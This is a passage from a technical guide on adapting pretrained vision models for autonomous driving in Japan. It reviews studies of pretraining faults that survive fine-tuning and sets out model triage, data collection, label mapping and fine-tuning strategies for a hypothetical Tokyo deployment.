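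With a frozen backbone, the square caused more errors in the models with marked pre-training than in the controls on several target datasets. Full fine-tuning reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. Marking a small share of the pre-training pictures was enough to produce the effect. Marking more made the pre-trained model more sensitive to the square, but the sensitivity left after fine-tuning showed no clear trend. The company therefore can't assume that fine-tuning will remove a weak fault in the pre-trained model, or that a strong fault will leave a proportionately strong effect.

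Salman and colleagues then also put the square on the fine-tuning images, spread evenly across the classes so that it no longer indicated any of them. Some of the planted fault survived with a frozen backbone, but it disappeared with full fine-tuning. This is the cleanest evidence on what determines whether a fault survives, because the source of the fault was the same and only the local images and the trainable weights varied.

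The result for full fine-tuning may depend on the network. In tests of other standard architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the square still caused errors when the backbone was frozen, but under full fine-tuning every other architecture resisted it better than ResNet-18 did. In an earlier experiment closer to driving, Gu and colleagues planted a marker in a stop-sign dataset and found that stop-sign detectors still responded to it after fine-tuning. Both experiments used deliberate markers, which are probably easier for a network to learn than the accidental patterns in highway footage.

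### Faults from ordinary image content

In another experiment, Salman and colleagues replaced the square with people. They built a training set from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so that dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. They pre-trained a model to tell dogs from cats, then fine-tuned it on 485 pictures of each animal with nobody in them. The fine-tuned model was still more likely to predict "dog" when a person was present, whether they froze the backbone or fine-tuned the whole model. A control model pre-trained without people was much less affected, though it showed a slight preference, which they attribute to other objects that tend to appear alongside people.

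This closely resembles the yellow-line problem. In the first dataset, the presence of people predicted "dog", just as a yellow line predicts "left edge" on US highways, and nothing in the fine-tuning pictures taught the model otherwise.

Their experiment with faces is harder to explain in this way. They pre-trained a model to classify faces as old or young on 10,000 pictures from CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. In these pictures, 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young ones were women. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 different faces, which were all women in one version and 20% or 50% men in two others. Half the faces of each gender were old, so gender did not help to predict age in any version. Yet the model remained more sensitive to gender than a control model pre-trained on balanced data, under both frozen and full fine-tuning. The paper is inconsistent about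 which of the mixed sets its main plot shows, but its appendix reports the same outcome for all three versions.

So balanced local data did not fully correct the fault here, even when all the weights could change. Salman and colleagues do not explain why balanced data worked for the yellow square but not for gender. One plausible reason is that a network can ignore a yellow square without losing accuracy, whereas the features that indicate gender, such as hair and skin texture, also help estimate age.

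Salman and colleagues also looked for faults that models learn from the unmodified ImageNet dataset. ImageNet has classes for chain-link fences and tennis balls, and a model trained on it tends to predict those classes when someone overlays a wire mesh or a yellow disc on an unrelated picture. CIFAR-10 has neither class. When the researchers overlaid the mesh on CIFAR-10 test pictures, an ImageNet model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 shifted heavily towards one of the ten classes, while a model trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights spread its answers almost evenly. The disc had a similar effect, and so did the mesh on models fine-tuned for birds, flowers, food and scenes.

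The model trained from scratch is the control, and it rules out CIFAR-10 as the source of the fault. It doesn't prove that ImageNet's fence pictures were responsible, because the pre-trained model also learned from the rest of ImageNet. Repeating the experiment with the fence class removed from ImageNet would test that.

### When the local data corrected the fault

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They pre-trained a larger network, ResNet50, to classify celebrity faces by gender, which gave it strong features for gender. They also pre-trained three control models to detect hats, fringes or chubby faces. Then they fine-tuned every weight of each model on 1,024 faces to recognise one of 11 other attributes, such as earrings. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate,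 which is the share of people without the attribute whom the model wrongly labels as having it.

The gender model ended up more biased than the most biased control for four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Inheritance was more likely when the attribute was strongly associated with one gender in the fine-tuning data, and when it was harder to see than gender.

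More fine-tuning data reduced the difference in bias between the gender model and the control, until the two were about the same after roughly 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags. Models trained from scratch on small datasets were less biased but also much less accurate, so discarding the pre-trained model would have been a poor remedy.

Wang and Russakovsky then changed the composition of the fine-tuning set while keeping its size at 1,024 images. Women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in the test set. The researchers raised that share in the fine-tuning set only, either by collecting different images or by weighting some existing ones more heavily. These are the results for a network pre-trained with MoCo, a method that needs no labels. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen face with eye bags above one without. A negative difference means more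 false positives for men.

| Women among training faces with eye bags | AUC, different images | Difference in false positive rate | AUC, reweighted images | Difference in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

At 30%, new images removed about two-fifths of the difference with no measurable loss of accuracy. Reweighting was less effective but required no new images, so it would suit a company whose Tokyo data already includes a few yellow lines. It cannot help if the data includes none, because there would be no examples to reweight.

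Wang and Russakovsky also tested what happens when pre-training leaves out one version of a class. They pre-trained two models on different versions (for example, blond or brown hair within "light hair"), then fine-tuned both on the same mixture. With 128 fine-tuning images, the model that had not been pre-trained on a version scored 0.124 lower in AUC on it than the model that had. With 1,024 images, the gap was 0.036. When the version missing from a model's pre-training made up 30% of the positive examples instead of 10%, that model caught up in 6 of 12 pairs with 128 images and in 8 of 12 with 1,024.

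Household objects gave a similar result. Wang and Russakovsky compared a model pre-trained on ImageNet, most of whose pictures come from richer regions, with one pre-trained on GeoDE, a more geographically varied collection. They fine-tuned both on 128 images, 10% of them from Dollar Street, which shows homes around the world. On Dollar Street objects, the ImageNet model scored 8.4% and the GeoDE model 13.1%. When they raised the share of Dollar Street images to 20%, the ImageNet model scored 21.7%. About 13 more Dollar Street images therefore improved the score more than pre-training on GeoDE did. The inherited disadvantage may still have remained, because the extra images might have improved the GeoDE model too.

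### Missing cases and counterexamples

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent faults because they froze layers. This explains only part of the disagreement, since the dog, face and fence faults also survived full fine-tuning. Freezing layers also doesn't always preserve a fault. Wang and Russakovsky cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which retraining only the last layer helped models overcome misleading correlations, although the comparable experiments used 130,216 faces.

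The local data explain more of the difference. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, about 12 times the number that removed the inherited bias for eye bags, yet the fence fault remained after fine-tuning on all of them. Those pictures provided almost no training signal against responding to wire mesh. In the eye-bag experiment, by contrast, the fine-tuning set contained men without eye bags and women with them. A model that relied on gender to predict eye bags would get these examples wrong, and training would change its weights in response.

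More local data can even strengthen a fault if the data contain the correlation behind it. Wang and Russakovsky selected the half of COCO in which the objects in a picture best predicted the gender of the people in it. When they raised the number of fine-tuning images from 1,000 to 10,000, the difference in bias between the gender model and its control grew. They suggest that the model kept the correlation because it was so useful on this dataset.

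For the example company, 100,000 Tokyo images without a yellow line may do less to correct this fault than a few hundred with yellow lines between lanes of traffic going the same way. Yellow lines along the road's edge would fit the American interpretation and could reinforce it. As with the faces in Salman and colleagues' experiment, though, counterexamples may not correct the fault completely, particularly if the misleading feature also helps with the task.

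### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

The experiments so far compared a model's errors with those of a control. In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) instead measured how far fine-tuning changes the features themselves. They collected pictures of objects alone and of the same objects with a man or a woman, then ranked pairs of these groups by how similar their features were, both before and after fine-tuning. Their Bias Transfer Score is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A score of 1 means the order did not change, and a score near 0 means the two orders are nearly unrelated.

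| Pre-trained model | Score after fine-tuning on COCO | Score after fine-tuning on Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet with labels | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet with labels | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| BiT, larger ImageNet with labels | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, web images with text | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| SimCLR, ImageNet without labels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| MoCo, ImageNet without labels | 0.37 | 0.27 |

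For five of the six models, the order changed more after fine-tuning on Open Images, the larger dataset. Ranjit and colleagues also conclude that models pre-trained with labels keep more of their associations than models pre-trained without them. The scores support this only weakly, because SimCLR scored about as high as BiT on COCO, and the two ResNets, trained on the same labelled images, scored 0.07 and 0.87.

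A high score can be a good sign, because some of the similarities a model preserves are useful. The features of a car alone, for instance, should resemble those of a car with a driver. In the yellow-line example, an engineer could measure whether the features of yellow lines are still closer to those of kerbs than to those of white lines. This would indicate where a fault might come from, but the later layers could still classify the lines correctly.

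### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The experiments by Salman and colleagues and by Wang and Russakovsky are classification studies from before 2025, and they used networks much smaller than many now in use. More recent work provides some evidence on both sides.

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, found no consistent inheritance of bias across ten versions of CLIP. They froze each CLIP backbone and a language model, and trained a small network between them to answer questions about images and write captions. They then checked whether the versions with more gender, ethnic or skin-tone bias before this training also had more afterwards. None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). The average similarity between the ten models' features also rose from 0.940 to 0.994 after training, which they argue makes pre-training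 bias largely irrelevant.

This conclusion is too broad for inherited faults in general. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect. A correlation across models also can't detect a fault that all of them share. If every version of CLIP misread yellow lines equally before and after training, there would be no differences to correlate. The results on slices of the data are more directly useful, because they show that a backbone with a low average bias can still have a specific fault. The version with the fourth-lowest gender bias over a whole dataset had the highest bias on pictures of guitars.

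A result from medical imaging gives limited support to the explanation based on counterexamples. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a network pre-trained on ImageNet. One of its attention heads, the components that determine which parts of an image the network combines, concentrated on text in the corner of the image in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. After they fine-tuned every layer on 200 X-rays, the head still did so in 121 of the 123, or 98.4%. They argue that training never penalised this because the text was correlated with disease in the training data. They did not test this by fine-tuning a matching model on X-rays without text.

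The habit may also have had no effect on diagnoses. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled the head in a separately fine-tuned classifier, 4.9% of predictions changed on the affected images and 5.2% on the others. When they also disabled two other suspect heads, 9.8% changed on the affected images and 11.7% on the others. They infer that the network stores the same information in many other places, but the figures are equally consistent with a network that hardly uses the text. The 98.4% figure therefore measures persistent attention rather than persistent error.

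Work on rare classes suggests that pre-training still matters when a case is rare in both the pre-training data and the local data. *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (2025) reports that imbalance inherited from pre-training affected fine-tuned models more than imbalance in the local data did. For the example company, mopeds waiting side-on at a junction could be rare in both datasets. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025), a survey of methods for uneven datasets, lists how to diagnose and correct inherited imbalance among the open questions.

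There is also some evidence that image networks rely on where something appears in the picture, which matters when traffic changes sides. Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025) measured this reliance in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*. Removing position information greatly reduced accuracy on house numbers, where the task is to read the middle digit, but improved accuracy on satellite images. How much a network relies on position therefore depends on its training images. Highway footage should encourage this reliance, because the yellow line is always on the left. They did not test whether a network unlearns a position after fine-tuning on mirrored scenes.

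### How far the results apply to driving

An inherited fault would matter most in pedestrian detection. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier findings that detectors miss children more often than adults, and people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin. The eight detectors it tests on pedestrian images include a general object detector fine-tuned on pedestrian data. A higher miss rate for one group in such a detector doesn't show that the fault came from pre-training. Children, for example, are smaller in the image, and the fine-tuning data may contain too few of them. An engineer would need the zero-shot miss rates and a control model to separate these causes.

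There is still good reason to expect driving models to inherit faults. The linear argument does not depend on what the images show, and the last layer of a driving network learns by gradient descent, just as a classifier's does. The experiments with people, fences and faces show that the effect also occurs in deep networks with ordinary images, so it would be surprising if lane lines were an exception.

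How often faults survive fine-tuning, and how serious the problem is, remains much less certain. A driving model learns to predict boxes, lines and distances together, so labels for one task may change the features that another task uses. It may also have a larger backbone than ResNet-18, and Salman and colleagues' comparison of architectures suggests that some networks lose planted faults more readily than ResNet-18 does. The Boston and Singapore experiments don't answer these questions because they measured planned paths, not perception faults.

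The company should be especially careful with the figures of 512 and 4,096 images, because those images were portraits, mostly of different people in different settings. Consecutive frames of driving footage are nearly identical. At ten frames per second, 4,096 frames cover less than seven minutes and could contain only a handful of different yellow lines.

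## Choosing the starting model and the local data

Local images can correct only some of the errors a model makes in a new country. If the camera never captures a moped at the corner of a junction, or the model's output reaches the planner too late, more labelled footage will not help. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan et al., 2026) proposes a procedure, TRIAGE, for ruling out both problems before a team pays for data. It is for teams adapting a publicly released model to a vehicle they already own. The paper tests it on planners, which output a path, so the results apply only indirectly to a model that outputs boxes and lines.

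### Three gaps, of which local data can close one

A *sensing gap* exists when the vehicle's sensors don't capture information the task requires. If the example car has a single front camera with a 60° view, the camera covers 30° to each side of its axis. A moped waiting 8 m ahead and 6 m to the left is about 37° off that axis, so it is outside the image.

Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning cannot close such a gap. Let S be the full view and M(S) a cropped version of it. A model with the full view could always crop it first and then apply any rule that works on the cropped view. The lowest achievable error, R\*, therefore satisfies

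R\*(M(S)) ≥ R\*(S)

If the best decision depends on what the crop removed, the left side is strictly larger, no matter how much local data the team collects. But a model can sometimes infer what is missing. When the moped was 20 m ahead, it was only 17° off the axis, so a model that combines several frames could still take it into account. The team therefore can't always tell from a list of sensors whether a gap exists.

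A *latency gap* exists when the model's output arrives too late for the vehicle to use. At 60 km/h, the example car travels 8.3 m in half a second. Fine-tuning can teach a model to predict how a scene usually changes in that time, but the model still cannot detect that a cyclist swerved after the camera took the image.

The *distribution gap* comes from unfamiliar appearance, road layout or behaviour, and it is the only gap that local data can close. The yellow-line problem is a distribution gap if the camera records the line's colour clearly.

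### The five stages

1. The team compares the sensors each candidate model needs with those on the vehicle. It excludes a model that needs a missing view, unless it can convert the available images, in which case the converted version becomes a new candidate.
2. It checks that the model fits in the computer's memory, then measures the time from the camera capturing an image to the finished output, on the vehicle's own computer with its usual software running. The 95th percentile must meet a deadline set in advance.
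3. It runs the remaining models on about ten minutes of local recordings. It darkens, compresses, crops and shrinks the images to measure how much the outputs change, and checks that planned turns go the same way as the driver's.
4. It selects the model with the best score on the most relevant benchmark and keeps the runner-up as a challenger.
5. It fine-tunes the selected model while monitoring its accuracy, its sensitivity to altered images and how much it still relies on the image. It then tests the model in *closed loop*, where the model's output steers the vehicle and so affects what the camera sees next.

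A high benchmark score does not make up for failing either of the first two stages. If no model passes, the team learns which requirement the models failed and may need a wider-angle camera or a faster computer.

### What the benchmarks and simulator runs found

Huang and colleagues scored the models by city on NAVSIM, using recorded trips. Some of the results were:

| Model | Input | Singapore | Boston | Las Vegas | Pittsburgh |
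|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoStatusMLP | Vehicle's own motion, no images | 52.9 | 63.8 | 78.9 | 55.8 |
| LTF | Three cameras | 74.8 | 82.6 | 91.2 | 82.1 |
| TransFuser | Three cameras and lidar | 76.8 | 80.8 | 91.0 | 79.9 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | Front camera | 86.2 | 89.5 | 93.7 | 89.0 |
| ReCogDrive | Front camera | 85.7 | 89.3 | 94.7 | 88.8 |
| DriveVA | Front camera, video | 87.6 | 91.1 | 94.0 | 89.6 |

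Every model scored lowest in Singapore, including EgoStatusMLP, which uses no images, so unfamiliar-looking streets cannot fully explain the low scores there. EgoStatusMLP also scored higher in Las Vegas than TransFuser did in Singapore with three cameras and lidar. Such scores are weak evidence for choosing a backbone to read lane lines.

The 1,085 closed-loop runs took place in the CARLA simulator. SimLingo, one of the strongest models there, completed every route in one town without a collision. When the researchers imposed a 500 ms deadline and had the vehicle repeat its last command whenever an output was late, SimLingo collided on 80% to 90% of routes across three towns. In another test, they froze the camera image for up to three seconds but let the model keep planning from its current speed and position. Collisions stayed close to their usual rate, so the danger of a delay depends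 heavily on how the vehicle uses old outputs.

They also compared narrowing the view with lowering the resolution. Cropping an image to the central 75% of its width and height keeps 56% of its pixels, as does shrinking the whole image to 75% of each dimension. On recorded images, cropping moved the planned path 2.2 to 5.7 times as far as lowering the resolution did. In CARLA, cropping to 60% of each dimension reduced SimLingo's driving score from 94.0 to 71.4, while lowering the resolution by the same proportion did not change it. Another model, UniAD, showed no clear difference between the two.

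They advise reducing resolution before field of view, which may be bad advice for reading lines and signs. The front camera in NAVSIM has a focal length of 1,545 pixels, so a line 15 cm wide and 40 m ahead is 1,545 × 0.15/40 ≈ 5.8 pixels wide. At a third of the resolution, it is 1.9 pixels wide, and its colour starts to blend with the asphalt's. A planner may be able to follow the road without that colour, but the Tokyo model needs it to identify the line.

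Next, they tested how much fine-tuning could repair the damage from cropping the images. They fine-tuned copies of ReCogDrive on full and cropped images, with the backbone frozen in some copies and trainable in others. The table shows how much error the crop added on turns, measured two seconds ahead.

| Width and height kept | Backbone | Extra error before fine-tuning | Extra error after | Share recovered |
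|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Frozen | 0.221 m | 0.056 m | 75% |
| 60% | Trained, two runs | 0.218 m | 0.022 m and 0.026 m | 90% and 88% |
| 30% | Frozen | 0.371 m | 0.133 m | 64% |
| 30% | Trained | 0.370 m | 0.090 m | 76% |

With the backbone trained, the error remaining after the milder crop was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the apparent sensing gap had come from freezing the backbone, so a team that tried only a frozen backbone might have bought a new camera unnecessarily. The stronger crop left a measurable error whether the backbone was frozen or trained.

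A small local dataset can also make a model less robust. Fine-tuning a simulation-trained TransFuser model on 20,000 real city images reduced its path error from 8.0 m to 1.4 m. After fine-tuning on only the first 1,000 images, however, darkening the images changed the model's plans 2.4 times as much as before fine-tuning, and compressing them changed the plans 3.4 times as much. ReCogDrive showed no such increase, so the effect depends on the model and the training method.

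### The vehicle trial

Huang and colleagues then applied all five stages to an electric van. Its factory front camera had a 24.7° field of view, but the image-based models needed at least 64°, so none of those models passed. The researchers added wide-angle cameras and reprojected the images to match the input each model required.

They set a deadline of 1.2 s for the second stage. DriveVA, which had the best benchmark score, took 0.95 s to compute a plan in the laboratory. On the van, the 95th-percentile time from image to finished plan was 1.58 s, because the system also had to wait for frames and convert them. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by 4 ms. DriveVLA-W0 had the best score among the models that passed, and LTF became the challenger.

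Five models each made five attempts at a 143 m route with a right turn, with a safety driver ready to take over. DriveVA and ReCogDrive never finished, DriveVLA-W0 finished four times, and LTF and a fifth model, Latent-WAM, finished every time. The latency test had predicted which models would fail, but delay may not have been the reason. The researchers acknowledge that 4 ms cannot explain ReCogDrive's failures. DriveVA's plans relied on images with a median age of 2.26 s in an earlier drive, but LTF completed all three of its trips when the researchers delayed its plans to a median age of 2.34 s. LTF also completed one more of the five trips than DriveVLA-W0 and stayed further from the road edge, despite scoring six points lower on the benchmark.

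To test the last stage, they fine-tuned LTF on 2,667 samples from three local drives. On a fourth drive that included new streets, its average path error fell from 1.12 m to between 0.84 m and 0.88 m across three training runs. The checks on sensitivity and reliance on the image raised no warning. But when the fine-tuned model drove the van, it drifted to the right on both trips, and the safety driver had to take over after about 70 m, so the researchers withheld the model.

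A likely explanation is that every image in the recorded test came from a human driver's path. When a model drives, a small error moves the vehicle off that path, and the next image is taken from a position that was rare in the training data. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a structural weakness of models that learn by imitating drivers.

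The example model could have a similar fault. If it traced every line 15 cm too far to the right, a test might still count the lines as correct while the planner steered off-centre. The company therefore needs to test the fine-tuned model and its planner together, first in simulation and then on a closed course.

### Comparing candidates after fine-tuning

The zero-shot score is a poor basis for choosing between models that pass the first two stages. In *Enhancing Vision-Based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Reda, El sheimy and Moussa took detectors pre-trained on COCO's everyday photographs and tested them on KITTI's driving images. The scores are mean average precision, out of 100, which measures how well a detector finds objects and how accurately it places boxes around them. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

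| Detector | Before fine-tuning | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11-L | 51.3 | 64.9 | 76.2 |
| RT-DETR-L | 34.3 | 61.7 | 79.1 |

RT-DETR-L started 17 points behind and finished 2.9 points ahead. The shift here was from general photographs to driving, and another training run could change such a small final lead. Even so, the example company should fine-tune at least two candidates on the same Tokyo sample before choosing one, and train them long enough for the slower one to catch up. A candidate it doesn't choose can serve as a control model.

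### Finding where the differences occur

The engineers can start collecting data by listing what differs between the US and Japan, using Japan's traffic rules and the errors in the zero-shot test. For each item, they note whether it occurs in the ODD and whether the US footage contained it. If no streetcar line crosses the ODD, they need no streetcar images.

They then need to find the remaining items without driving every street. Wu and colleagues did this for traffic signs, using public street-view pictures to choose training data for a detector pre-trained in Germany. They compared two ways of scoring a location. One used CLIP to measure how different the whole picture was from German driving images. The other had a vision-language model describe each sign by eight attributes: its category, shape, border colour, background colour, symbol colour, symbol, text and language. The score for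 a sign a is the number of attributes that differ from the most similar German sign b:

d(a) = min over b of the number of attributes on which a and b differ

A location's score is the sum of its signs' scores. With American signs as the reference, the Japanese stop sign would score about 3, because it differs from the American stop sign only in shape, text and language. The company would have to adjust the method for Japan, because nearly every sign with Japanese text would differ in text and language. A street full of ordinary direction signs could then outrank one with a single stop sign. Leaving those two attributes out of the score would avoid this.

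The attribute method worked better than choosing locations at random. Wu and colleagues' detector reached an average precision of 0.639 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with 25% of the Polish data, and 0.640 with all of it. The 25% selection also beat a random selection of 50%. When both methods used 25% of the data, the attribute method's average precision was higher than random selection's by 0.043 in Poland, 0.054 in Sweden and 0.076 in France. Selecting by CLIP distance gained only 0.002 in Poland, partly because the distances were affected by unusual pictures that had nothing to do with signs.

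These savings are somewhat uncertain. Training on 75% of the Polish data gave 0.667, better than training on all of it. The researchers attribute this to redundant and noisy images, but if it is variation between runs, a gain of 0.043 is less impressive. They had already collected the driving footage and looked up street-view pictures at the same coordinates, so the experiment shows that a team can label and train on fewer images, but it did not test whether the team could also drive less. Locations without street-view pictures automatically scored zero, so the method would overlook unusual signs there.

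They estimate that scanning every road in Poland would cost $8,596, assuming one picture every 20 m and 200 tokens (the units of text the provider charges for) per picture. The estimate is probably too low, since their written instructions alone seem to exceed 200 tokens. But even ten times that amount could be reasonable compared with months of test driving.

The main limitation for the example company is that the detector only separated signs from background. It could find the Japanese stop sign, but the next stage could still misclassify it as "yield". The instructions to the vision-language model also excluded road markings, so the company would have to write its own questions about line colour, pattern and the direction of travel on each side.

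### Mapping labels between countries

Before combining American and Japanese data, the engineers have to decide which labels mean the same thing. Matching by name or appearance alone would carry the American interpretation into the new labels. It is safer to record appearance and function separately:

| Japanese sign or marking | Closest American appearance | Function to record | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
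| Black-on-yellow warning sign | Warning sign | Warning | Keep the class and check individual symbols |
| Red triangular stop sign | Yield sign | Stop | Add the new appearance to the "stop" class |
| Broken white centre line | Line between lanes in the same direction | Divides opposing traffic; crossing to overtake allowed | Change the function |
| Solid yellow line between lanes in the same direction | Left edge of a divided highway | No lane changes | Use the function of the American double solid white line |
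| One-sided line forbidding lane changes | None on the source highways | Lane changes forbidden from one side | Add a class that records the side |

Some mappings lose information. If the company reduces both countries' labels to "solid line" and "broken line", every label remains correct, but the model can no longer learn the rule from them. The engineers should also keep the original labels so they can redo the mapping without relabelling the images.

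Missing classes can also create false labels. If the American labellers never marked mopeds, training would treat every moped in their footage as background, contradicting the Tokyo labels. The engineers can add the missing labels or exclude mopeds from the error calculation on American images.

### Mirroring American images

A company could also simulate left-hand traffic by mirroring its existing footage. Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* with PilotNet, a model that predicts a steering angle directly from an image. They pre-trained one version on normal US images and another on mirrored ones, then fine-tuned each for Australian highways on 30,000 local frames. They repeated the experiment with a ResNet. The table gives the mean squared steering error on Australian roads.

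| Training | PilotNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| US images only | 343.59 | 359.57 |
| Mirrored US images only | 930.03 | 824.27 |
| US images, then Australian | 4.17 | 4.18 |
| Mirrored US images, then Australian | 3.51 | 3.88 |

Mirroring before fine-tuning reduced the squared error by 16% for PilotNet and 7% for ResNet. For PilotNet, this means the typical error fell from about 2.0 to 1.9 degrees, a small gain compared with that from the Australian images themselves.

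Training on mirrored images gave worse results than training on normal ones if no Australian training followed. Mehraban and colleagues blame reversed signs, text and other asymmetric features. Reversed text seems unlikely to explain much, because they had shrunk the images to 200 by 66 pixels, which would make most of it illegible. Another possible cause is that the steering angles were not reversed along with the images. A left bend becomes a right bend when flipped, so the angle must change sign too, but they describe flipping the images without mentioning the angles. If the angles stayed the same, the model would have learned to steer the wrong way, which would fit the negative correlations between its predictions and the correct angles (−0.47 for PilotNet and −0.55 for ResNet).

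Mirroring an image puts oncoming traffic, the median and the passing lane on the correct side for Japan. It also reverses text and turns a left arrow into a right arrow. The engineers must flip the labels with the image. In an image of width W, a box from x₁ to x₂ becomes a box from W − x₂ to W − x₁, and "left lane" becomes "right lane". They could use mirrored images to train the model to detect vehicles and road layout, while excluding signs and arrows from the error calculation.

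Mirroring US images does not correct the yellow-line fault. On a mirrored US highway, the yellow line still marks the edge of the roadway, but on the right. A model trained on these images could mistake a yellow centre line on its right in Tokyo for the edge of the roadway. The company should not use mirrored images to teach the model what yellow lines mean.

### Local, mixed-country and unlabelled data

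Training only on Tokyo data gives the model consistent Japanese labels and keeps the dataset small. It is a sensible baseline, but the dataset may lack rare events, and the model may forget some of what it could do before.

Mixed-country data adds examples of rare vehicles, weather and signs. The sign classifiers that Zhao and colleagues trained on many countries lost only a few points in a country they had left out. The difficulty is changed meaning. If m Japanese images and n American images look alike but have opposite labels, the training loss

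−m log p − n log(1 − p)

is lowest at p = m/(m + n), where p is the predicted probability of the Japanese function. With 1,000 Japanese images and 9,000 American ones, the model would give the correct function in Tokyo a probability of only 10%. It can do better if the surroundings reveal the country, or if the engineers supply the country as an input.

*Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested such an input in a planner trained on data from Singapore and ten US cities. The planner's average path error was 1.16 m without the city input and 1.05 m with both the city input and additional training objectives. In Singapore, the only one of these cities where traffic drives on the left, the error fell from 1.10 m to 1.03 m. But two older planners without the city input had errors of 1.01 m and 1.02 m there, so the experiment offers little evidence that a location input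 solves the problem of switching to left-hand traffic.

Unlabelled local footage is cheap, and a company can pre-train on it, as Naeinian and colleagues did with driving images, or have an existing model label it. Zhu and colleagues added unlabelled YouTube videos from each city, which reduced the average error from 1.05 m to 0.97 m and the error in Singapore to 0.94 m. The error rose slightly in one city, Austin.

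Automatic labels can reinforce inherited blind spots. If the example model labels every yellow line in Tokyo as the left edge, further training on those labels will strengthen the mistake. Xu and colleagues recommend manual labels for rare and safety-critical scenes and automatic labels for common ones. They also suggest scoring each scene's value as a weighted sum of its danger, the model's uncertainty and its difference from existing training data. The uncertainty measure could miss the yellow lines, since the model may be confident in its inherited mistake. Engineers should therefore use the list of known differences to select scenes with these lines, whatever the model's confidence.

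### A data plan for Tokyo

Suppose the company can afford to label 20,000 images. It first checks that its camera and computer meet the model's requirements. Then, before anyone collects footage, it assigns each street entirely to training or testing. The numbers below cover only the training data and are a starting point rather than an established requirement.

| Scenes to collect | Places | Images |
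|---|---|---|
| Ordinary streets across the ODD | 600 | 12,000 |
| Solid yellow lines between lanes in the same direction | 120 | 2,400 |
| Solid yellow centre lines | 60 | 1,200 |
| White centre lines, lane lines and road edges on similar streets | 100 | 2,000 |
| Triangular stop signs and signs with Japanese-only text | 80 | 1,600 |
| Bicycles and mopeds making two-step turns | 40 | 800 |

The engineers collect 20 images of each place, taking five well-spaced frames on each of four visits, on dry and wet roads by day and night. If the ODD covers 3,000 km of streets, checking a street-view picture every 20 m means looking at 150,000 pictures. The engineers can begin with approaches to large junctions, such as Iriya and Nishi-Azabu, where they know lane changes are restricted. They should confirm each line during the drive, because street-view pictures can be out of date.

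The 2,400 images of yellow lines between lanes are the counterexamples to the American interpretation. They should include lines on both sides of the car, occupied and empty neighbouring lanes, fresh and worn paint, and lines with and without reflective studs, so that the model can't rely on neighbouring cars or studs to interpret the lines.

Including the yellow centre lines prevents the opposite mistake. If every yellow line in the training set divided lanes in the same direction, the model could learn that yellow lines always do so, and report an oncoming lane as one the car could follow. People should label each line's function using arrows, signs and traffic in the full video, since a single frame may not reveal it. They should mark the function as unknown if the video is unclear.

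The model learns from white road edges that an edge need not be yellow, and from white centre lines that oncoming traffic may be on the other side of a white line.

If the company also mixes in 20,000 US highway images that each show a yellow left edge, solid yellow lines will have their American meaning in about 85% of the images that contain them. To counter this, the company can give the model the country as an input, show it the Japanese examples more often, or leave the function of yellow lines out of the error calculation on US images. The last option is the simplest for a model that will only drive in Japan.

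The company should label a quarter of the yellow-line places first, fine-tune both candidate models, and measure their errors on yellow lines from streets set aside for development. It can then add places in stages. If the errors keep falling, it should collect data from more places, even if the overall score has stopped improving. If the errors stay high for one model and fall for the other, the first model's pre-training is a likely cause. For every run, the engineers should record which places, labels and mapping rules they used, so that they can trace a new fault to a change in the data.

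## Fine-tuning without losing what the model already knew

The 20,000 Tokyo images in the data plan contain many yellow lines and parked cars, but probably very little fallen cargo or shredded tyre, which were fairly common in the example model's US highway training data. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's ability to detect such debris even if no Tokyo image trains it to ignore debris. How much the model forgets depends partly on which weights the engineers allow to change, and in what order.

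### How fine-tuning damages features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard explanation. When developers attach a new output layer to a pre-trained backbone, its weights start at zero or at random values, so its first predictions are poor. Full fine-tuning reduces the error by changing the output layer and the backbone together, so the features shift to suit an output layer that has learned almost nothing yet. They shift mostly for images like those in the local data. By the end of training, the output layer fits these altered features but no longer fits those of other images.

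In the linear case, the model's output is v·Bx, where the matrix B is the backbone and v is the output layer. For one image with correct answer y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

2(v·Bx − y)vxᵀ

Fine-tuning therefore never changes Bu for a direction u at right angles to every training input, just as fine-tuning on white lines did not change the weight on "yellow". Unlike that weight, which was a fault, the unchanged Bu is useful knowledge, but the output layer applied to it has changed.

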